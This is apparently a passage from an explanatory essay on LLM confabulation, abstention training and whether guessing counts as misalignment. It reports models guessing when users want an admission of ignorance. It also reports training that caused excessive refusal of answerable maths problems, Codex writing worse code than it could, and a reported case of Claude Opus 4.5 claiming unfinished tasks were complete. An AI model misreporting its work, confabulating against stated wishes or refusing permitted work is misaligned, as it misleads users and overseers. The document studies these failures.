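Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The proofs establish that a calibrated predictor must make errors on arbitrary facts, and that never abstaining gives the highest expected score under right-or-wrong marking. The survey shows that most prominent benchmarks used such marking. The *Nature* version adds tests on SimpleQA, which show how existing models respond to a stated rule.

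This scoring may be why current models guess, but that remains a hypothesis. It is plausible because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. However, Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested on a small scale how rewards affect abstention. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with two versions of the reward. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when it also scored −1, but persisted when it scored 0. It is harder to test whether benchmarks that count abstention as an error have a similar effect on leading models by influencing developers' choices.

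### Other reasons to guess

Training a model to imitate correct answers can teach it to guess, even if guessing is never rewarded. Wei and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the correct answers to CRAG questions, whether or not it had already learned those facts. When it answered new questions without search results, its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, its right answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%, and its abstentions fell from about 15% to zero. The examples seem to have taught it to give a specific answer to every question, even when it doesn't know the facts.

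Human raters may encourage guessing too. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which responses are better, and a rater who doesn't check a confident answer may prefer it to "I don't know". Suppose raters give 1 point to any answer that looks right and subtract 3 points for one they recognise as false, but recognise only a fifth of the false answers. A false answer then scores $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average, however unlikely the guess is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, but raters' preferences may not be the cause.

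A third possibility is that the part of a model's computation that chooses a response has only weak access to the model's uncertainty. Such a model would make poor decisions under any scoring rule. The negative scores of the four leading models fit this explanation, since the prompt stated the penalty for errors. But a strong habit of answering could also explain them. In the post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues note that access to uncertainty may matter more when a model has partial knowledge. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge how confident to be.

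Training helps distinguish these explanations. If models answer mainly because of incentives or habits, changing the reward should make them abstain on the questions they would get wrong. If they have only weak access to their own uncertainty, the same change should mostly make them abstain more often, including on many questions they would have answered correctly.

### Training on a model's own disagreement

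*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) was an early test by the Oxford group behind semantic entropy. The team drew ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 2,000 training questions. If the semantic entropy of the answers was above a threshold, they paired the question with "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they paired it with the model's own usual answer, right or wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on these pairs. The labels required no correct answers, although the team used some to choose the threshold.

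They measured the results by a distance from perfect performance. For a test of $D$ questions with $C$ right answers and $I$ wrong ones, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

The score of a model that never abstains is its error rate, and a model that always abstains scores 0.71. Lower scores are better. The table gives averages over several datasets.

| Test | Original model | Trained on entropy | Trained on correctness |
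|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence answers, familiar dataset | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 |
| Short answers, familiar dataset | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 |
| Full-sentence answers, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 |

Training on entropy reduced the distance by 4% to 10%. The 30.1% reduction that the paper reports is relative to a rival method that treats different wordings as different answers. The gains are small, but they matter for the fourth link because a model that answered only once had learned to decline based on how much its sampled answers would have disagreed. Some of the improvement carried over to new datasets. Entropy labels also worked better than correctness labels, which fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that entropy is easier to predict from activations than correctness is.

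### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence as a number. It reasons about the question, answers, discusses its uncertainty and gives a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence has an expected reward of $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19. The model could get 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

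The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They trained another copy to maximise correctness alone. The table compares ways of getting a confidence score. The columns marked "new" show averages over six other datasets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | AUROC, new | Calibration error | Calibration error, new |
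|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward: stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward: answer's token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward: linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward: separately trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward: stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what we would see if it claimed certainty every time. The combined reward made stated confidence informative and reduced accuracy only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the new datasets, accuracy was slightly higher with the combined reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34.

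Calibration on new datasets was still poor in absolute terms, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Its training also didn't reward abstaining, so someone would have to choose a confidence cut-off below which to withhold its answers.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$. Their training method draws several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose two responses are right, four are wrong and two abstain. The average is −0.25, so training encourages abstention on that question. If five are right, one is wrong and two abstain, the average is 0.5 and training discourages it. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its own samples are wrong more often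 than right.

The next table gives results without search results, averaged over CRAG and three datasets that the team did not use in training.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

Training on CRAG can also improve accuracy, so the fairest comparison is between the two trained versions of each model. In that comparison, Llama's right answers fell by 5.7 points and its wrong answers fell by 42.8 points. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's right answers had fallen by more than its wrong ones.

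A rough conversion puts this on the same scale as the detectors. If we treat the version that abstains as the other version with some answers withheld, and assume bell curves of equal width as before, Llama's abstentions are as selective as a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 on CRAG and between 0.73 and 0.84 on the three new datasets. These figures are approximate because the two versions don't give exactly the same answers, but they suggest that a model answering once can learn to abstain about as well as it could with a typical detector.

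Over-abstention depends on the reward. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with search results under different rewards for abstaining and got the following results on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced errors by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate values worked best in larger models.

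Supervised training can over-generalise, so that a model abstains on questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama to reply "I don't know" to training questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts. On elementary mathematics problems, this copy abstained 91.3% of the time, and the share it answered correctly fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The copy trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% of the same problems and answered 84.6% correctly.

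*KARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs with fixed three-way rewards in which models abstained too much early in training and never recovered. On a hard question, the sampled responses may all be wrong answers or abstentions, so training favours abstention. Once every response to a question is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the question provides no training signal. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the credit for abstaining according to the model's own sampled attempts. This beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets without reducing accuracy.

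### Learning to notice a flawed question

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain when a question lacks necessary information and to explain what is missing. Apart from a reward for using the right format, the model earned 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and 0.7 more for a correct explanation. On an answerable question, it earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

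This reward teaches a model little about gaps in its own knowledge, because a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than abstaining. Whether the model should abstain depends mostly on how likely the question is to be flawed. Suppose the model could always explain what was missing from a flawed question. If it had no chance of answering a sound question correctly, it should abstain when the probability that the question was flawed exceeded one half. If it were certain to answer a sound question correctly, that threshold would rise only to two thirds.

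The training worked well for its intended purpose. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while needless abstention on answerable ones rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Training without a penalty for needless abstention raised it to 36.2%. On two benchmarks not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%.

However, training on unanswerable questions lowered accuracy on the answerable ones. The full version got 57.2% of them right, compared with 67.5% for a version trained without any unanswerable questions, which almost never abstained.

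Liang and colleagues got much of the improvement without changing the model. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and needlessly on 23.2% of answerable ones. The model can't have learned much about detecting missing information from those examples, so it probably already had most of that ability.

### Does training connect a signal or create one?

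Training could make a model's responses depend on information it already has, or teach it a new way to recognise doubtful questions. Several results support the first possibility, at least for short factual answers. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the correctness-only model's token probabilities ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.72, although its stated confidence was useless. Training with the combined reward brought the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69, close to the 0.72 from token probabilities. Wei and colleagues also found that, before any training, taking the most common of several responses reduced errors and increased abstention. In Cheang and colleagues' study, refusal training mostly failed on associated errors, which sampling also detects poorly. A newly learned error detector would not obviously have shared this weakness.

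Other results suggest that training adds something. On new datasets, the confidence that Damani and colleagues trained a model to state had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities and 0.53 for the probe. In mathematics, the correctness-only model's token probabilities were barely better than chance (0.52), because it had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. With the combined reward, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. Some of the necessary information may have been present but missed by these simple measures. Measuring disagreement among complete solutions would have tested this better.

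A model might also learn which kinds of question are hard for models in general. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model to abstain, one on questions where its own answers disagree and the other on questions where the answers of a different, equally accurate model disagree. They could then compare the copies on new questions that only one of the two original models can answer. If the copy trained on its own disagreement made better decisions, its training must have drawn on information specific to that model. If both copies did equally well, they had probably learned which questions are generally hard. Measuring the original model's semantic entropy on the same questions would show whether the new abstentions follow a signal that existed before training. None of these training studies made that comparison.

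## Whether confabulation is a lack of capability or a misaligned policy

If training only connects a model's responses to information it already had, its earlier confabulations were a fault in its policy, whereas they reflected a missing ability if training creates that information. A model that lacks the ability needs more knowledge, a search tool or better self-monitoring. If the fault is in its policy, it needs different rewards, because more knowledge would only move its guessing to more obscure questions.

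AI safety researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues something other than what its designers or users want. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) gives the example of a chess program that loses to mediocre opponents but isn't misaligned, because it is trying to win and playing badly. The Thing of Things blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* explains why the difference matters by imagining a military drone that shoots a child. A drone that did so because it can't aim is much safer than one that aims well but has learned to shoot anyone wearing a hat.

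Confabulation is hard to classify because it involves both the ability to answer correctly and the ability to decline to answer. A model that has never learned a person's birthday can't give the right date, however it is rewarded, but it might still have been able to decline.

### A test from a code-writing model

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a test for misalignment in an appendix on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. A model counts as misaligned if three conditions hold:

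1. It gives response B when the user would prefer response A.
2. It is capable of giving A.
3. It is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" here covers anything the model can do after a change of prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, or direct changes to its internals, provided these draw out an existing ability instead of adding a new one. The conditions for misalignment are meant to be sufficient, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned in some other way.

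To apply the test, the team wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems. They showed Codex three buggy solutions or three correct ones, then gave it a new problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code regardless helped only a little. Codex was clearly capable of writing better code, because it did so after the correct examples.

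For the third condition, the team assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. That is reasonable when the difference between the two situations is in the prompt. With confabulation, the difference is whether the model has learned the fact, so the third condition needs much more evidence.

Chen and colleagues also considered whether the bugs had merely confused the model, which would be a failure of robustness. They thought this unlikely because Codex's training code contains plenty of similar mistakes. They conceded in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

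### Objections and later versions

Rohin Shah praised the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter, and a commenter objected that Codex was behaving as intended, because it was trained to find the most probable continuation of a text. Shah replied that he cared "whether it solves my problem", and asked whether the commenter would also excuse agents that exploit a badly specified reward. Dung considers a similar defence of ChatGPT, that it produces what human raters like, and replies that the ratings were only a means to helpful, honest and harmless text. Both replies seem right for confabulation too, because a developer whose scoring happens to reward guesses doesn't necessarily want guesses.

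Dung's own version compares a system's goals with those of its designers and infers misalignment once a lack of capability has been ruled out. He argues that ChatGPT's false and offensive statements are both cases of misalignment, partly because the desired output is no harder to produce than what the model already writes. This argument is weaker for false statements, because knowing when to write "I don't know" may be hard even though writing it is easy. Dung also points out that adding phrases such as "let's think this through step by step" to a prompt improves a model's answers, and concludes that the model already had the necessary knowledge. But a model that writes out its steps also does more computation, so the prompt may add some ability.

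*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) classes a question as solvable if more than half of a model's sampled responses are correct, then counts how often the model answers or refuses each kind of question. For Qwen3-32B, answers to unsolvable questions made up 20% of cases and refusals of solvable ones 3.4%, so the model erred more often by answering than by refusing. These counts don't test the third condition, because a model with no sign that it was about to fail would produce the same 20%.

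Another difficulty is establishing what the user wants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards, which makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure. He recommends specifying the intention in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

### An obscure birthday

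The question about Kalai's birthday meets that requirement. The prompt told DeepSeek-V3 to give a date only if it knew, so the user preferred "I don't know" to a guess. DeepSeek-V3 was also capable of abstaining, as it did on most questions in Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

To meet the third condition, the model would have to be able to recognise that it hadn't learned this birthday. Nobody has tested that directly, but results from another model are encouraging. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, Llama 3 8B refused most of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, though it also refused some it had answered correctly. Because 2,000 examples is far less data than pre-training uses, the fine-tuning may have drawn out a distinction Llama already made, in which case the result is evidence of capability. The birthday case probably meets all three conditions, though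 the model would make many mistakes in telling known facts from unknown ones.

*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests why an instruction to admit ignorance can fail. A model asked for a legal brief imitates a lawyer who knows the relevant cases. If the user adds "say so if you don't know", the model may imitate a lawyer who would obey that instruction but knows the cases, and so has no ignorance to admit. This can't explain every case, because a similar instruction removed most of the persistent errors in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

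### A false association repeated every time

Suppose a model always answers "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born. If the preferred response is to abstain, the third condition probably fails. Cheang and colleagues couldn't teach Llama 3 8B to refuse most such questions, even when they trained it on associated errors.

But the user would much rather have "Honolulu". If the model gives that answer when the question is worded differently, it is capable of giving it. It can presumably also tell a question about Obama's birthplace from one about where he taught law. Under a literal reading of the test, the model is then misaligned, although it may only have failed to retrieve a fact it had stored. The definition of "capable" seems too broad here, and the error is better described as a failure of robustness.

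Showing that a model is *not* capable of the right answer is also hard. Kim and colleagues note that trying more paraphrases can only move a question from "never right" to "sometimes right", so the share of "never right" questions is an upper limit on the knowledge a model can't reach. In their tests, the labels mostly stopped changing after about ten paraphrases.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sort errors in nearly the opposite way. They divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which is not:

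$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

They compare failures dominated by bias to pursuing a wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. On this view, the answer "Chicago" looks like misalignment, and the scattered birthdays look more like an accident.

The result depends on which outcome we measure. If a model picks one of 365 dates at random and we score the date by squared error, half of the expected error is variance. If the model always answers and we score only whether it answered or abstained, all of the error is bias, because its decision to answer never varies. The method suits tasks that call for one particular answer. To detect a policy of guessing, it would need to score whether the model answers or abstains.

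### A request for a best guess

Suppose the user asks for the same obscure birthday but adds, "Give me your best guess." The model names a wrong date that would change on another run. This is still a confabulation in Farquhar's sense, but the first condition fails because the user asked for a guess, so the model isn't misaligned on this test. If the guess later causes trouble, the user may wish the model had declined, but Großmann warns against that kind of hindsight.

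A model sampled at temperature 1 often doesn't return the date to which it assigns the highest probability. If that date has a probability of only 5%, the model will usually name a less likely one. The user asked for the *best* guess, and the model could have given a slightly better one.

Most real questions come with no such instructions, so the preferred response depends on how much harm an error would do. If the model is 60% confident in an answer, someone settling a friendly argument probably wants to hear it, while someone filling in a legal form probably doesn't. The scoring rules in the last section express this as a confidence threshold, and a prompt that states the penalty for errors makes the user's intention clear beforehand.

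### How much of the failure is policy

The third condition is a matter of degree, because a model can be better or worse at telling the two situations apart. One way to allow for this is to compare a model's score with the best score its signal could support. Any loss that would remain even at that best score is due to the signal.

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Its signal separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, as before. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0.

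| Penalty for an error | Score when it always answers | Best score using its signal | Score if it abstained on exactly its errors | Share of the loss due to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 463 | 700 | 21% |
| 3 | −200 | 253 | 700 | 50% |
| 9 | −2,000 | 82 | 700 | 77% |

With a penalty of 1, a better policy would recover only 63 of the 300 lost points, so the failure is mostly a lack of capability. With a penalty of 9, the failure is mostly one of policy, and much of the improvement requires no self-knowledge, because refusing every question would already raise the score from −2,000 to 0. The same model with the same signal can therefore have mainly a capability problem in casual conversation and mainly a policy problem in a hospital, where wrong answers do more harm.

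### One run, many runs or a whole product

These calculations assume that the model can use its signal in the run that produces the answer. If the signal can be decoded but the model can't use it, then within a single run the model can't distinguish the situations in a way that could affect its answer, and the failure is one of capability.

A system that samples ten answers can compute their disagreement even if no single run has access to it. When the sampled birthdays differ, the system clearly meets the third condition to some degree. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, comparing two answers raised scores even when the prompt stated the penalty, so the second run provided some information that the first had not used. But repeated sampling doesn't help with "Chicago", because the answers agree.

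A product with web search could look up either fact. If it didn't, the reason would usually be policy, even if the model inside it could not recognise its own ignorance. The verdict on the best guess could also change, since a user who asks for a guess would presumably prefer the true date if the product could easily find it. The developer sets part of the policy by deciding whether a search or a second answer is worth the cost, so anyone who calls confabulation a misaligned policy should specify whose policy they mean.

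### Incentives or self-access

Kalai and colleagues attribute persistent guessing largely to incentives. The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* calls hallucination "a story about alignment" and compares a model to a student who guesses on a multiple-choice test. Few students would write "John Smith" for every name they don't know, because they would feel foolish, but training has no equivalent of that embarrassment.

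Its claim that wrong guesses go unpunished in training is true of right-or-wrong marking, but next-token training heavily penalises a confident wrong guess. Still, neither method trains a model to abstain where a text or a correct answer would normally state a fact.

The best evidence for this position comes from changing the rewards. When Wei and colleagues stopped scoring abstention as badly as an error, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer wrong answers and lost few right ones. If the original problem had mainly been that the model couldn't tell which questions it could answer, it should have lost far more right answers when trained to abstain this much.

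A defender of the capability view can reply that incentives don't explain everything, since leading models still guessed too often when the prompt stated a large penalty. Habit could explain the guessing, but it is a weaker explanation for why refusal training failed on associated errors.

Yona and colleagues hold a version of the capability view, since they doubt that models can eliminate errors without withholding valid information. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog extends the idea to longer tasks, arguing that models should ideally report when they lack a capability, but that doing so is itself a capability they largely lack.

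The comment was a response to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 often left parts of large tasks undone and claimed to have finished, but typically admitted the omission at once when asked. This suggests that the model could tell finished work from unfinished work. But a direct question also prompts the model to look at the work again, so the admission doesn't show that the information was available when it wrote its report. The post leaves this open, and acknowledges that for many of its examples the line between an alignment problem and a capability problem is unclear.

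Some theorists go further and argue that hallucination is inevitable, because for any model there is a possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that a model could avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know". This is a good reply to the claim that false statements are unavoidable, but it doesn't address Yona and colleagues' concern about how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

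A stronger reply comes from their own proposal that models should express uncertainty instead of choosing between a plain answer and silence. "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" still gives the answer. To write it, a model needs access to its own uncertainty, but it doesn't have to identify which of its uncertain answers are wrong. If a hedged answer is preferred, the third condition becomes much easier to meet, and limited self-access is an excuse for fewer confident errors.

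### Sorting errors by type

If the birthday and "Chicago" have different causes, a single explanation can't cover all false answers. Farquhar and colleagues take this view when they separate confabulations from consistent errors and from falsehoods that training has rewarded. Incentives could still contribute to confabulation under their division, because training can reward answering in general without favouring any particular wrong answer.

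In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. They reserve the term "certainty misalignment" for errors a model makes confidently despite having the knowledge. To check the sorting, they shifted the models' activations in ways that should help only if the model had the knowledge. This corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of the others.

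Unlike Chen and colleagues, this classification uses "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between stored knowledge and output, which could be a simple retrieval failure. The birthday example, in which the sampled answers scatter, would count as ignorance with low certainty, although it is the better candidate for a misaligned policy on abstention.

Sorting errors is useful in practice because different kinds respond to different treatments. In tests by Kim and colleagues, seven uncertainty-based methods flagged errors and corrected 29.5% of those that some rewording could fix, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

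The best objection is that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, because the label depends on how many rewordings the researchers try or where they set the threshold for certainty. Kim and colleagues answer that the difference in correction rates held for every number of rewordings they tried, and for methods that don't use rewording. Even so, sorting by knowledge can't settle whether a model should have abstained, because that also depends on its access to its own uncertainty and on what the user wants.

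### Misalignment without an aim

Some people object to calling confabulation "misalignment". A reader of Thing of Things asked why, if hallucinations count, faults in ordinary software don't. The reader argued that alignment became worth studying because it described a new kind of risk, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile. A made-up birthday doesn't suggest hostility. Astral Codex Ten considered calling such answers lies but rejected the term because the model has no better answer to hide.

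The test by Chen and colleagues answers much of this objection. A faulty sorting program usually fails the second condition, because it doesn't contain a working version that a different request would bring out. A model that can abstain, and can tell when the user would want it to, differs from ordinary faulty software even if it has no aims. Redwood Research calls current models misaligned in this behavioural sense, but doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals or engage in intentional sabotage. If Anyone Builds It says hallucinations reveal both a limitation and a misalignment, but adds that "motivations" may not be the best description of the machinery that produces them.

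Many readers will still take the word "misaligned" to imply deceit. For scattered answers about obscure people, "a policy of guessing when the user would prefer an admission of ignorance" is longer but less likely to mislead. It also makes clear that the remedy is to change when the model answers, which doesn't require finding a hidden motive first.
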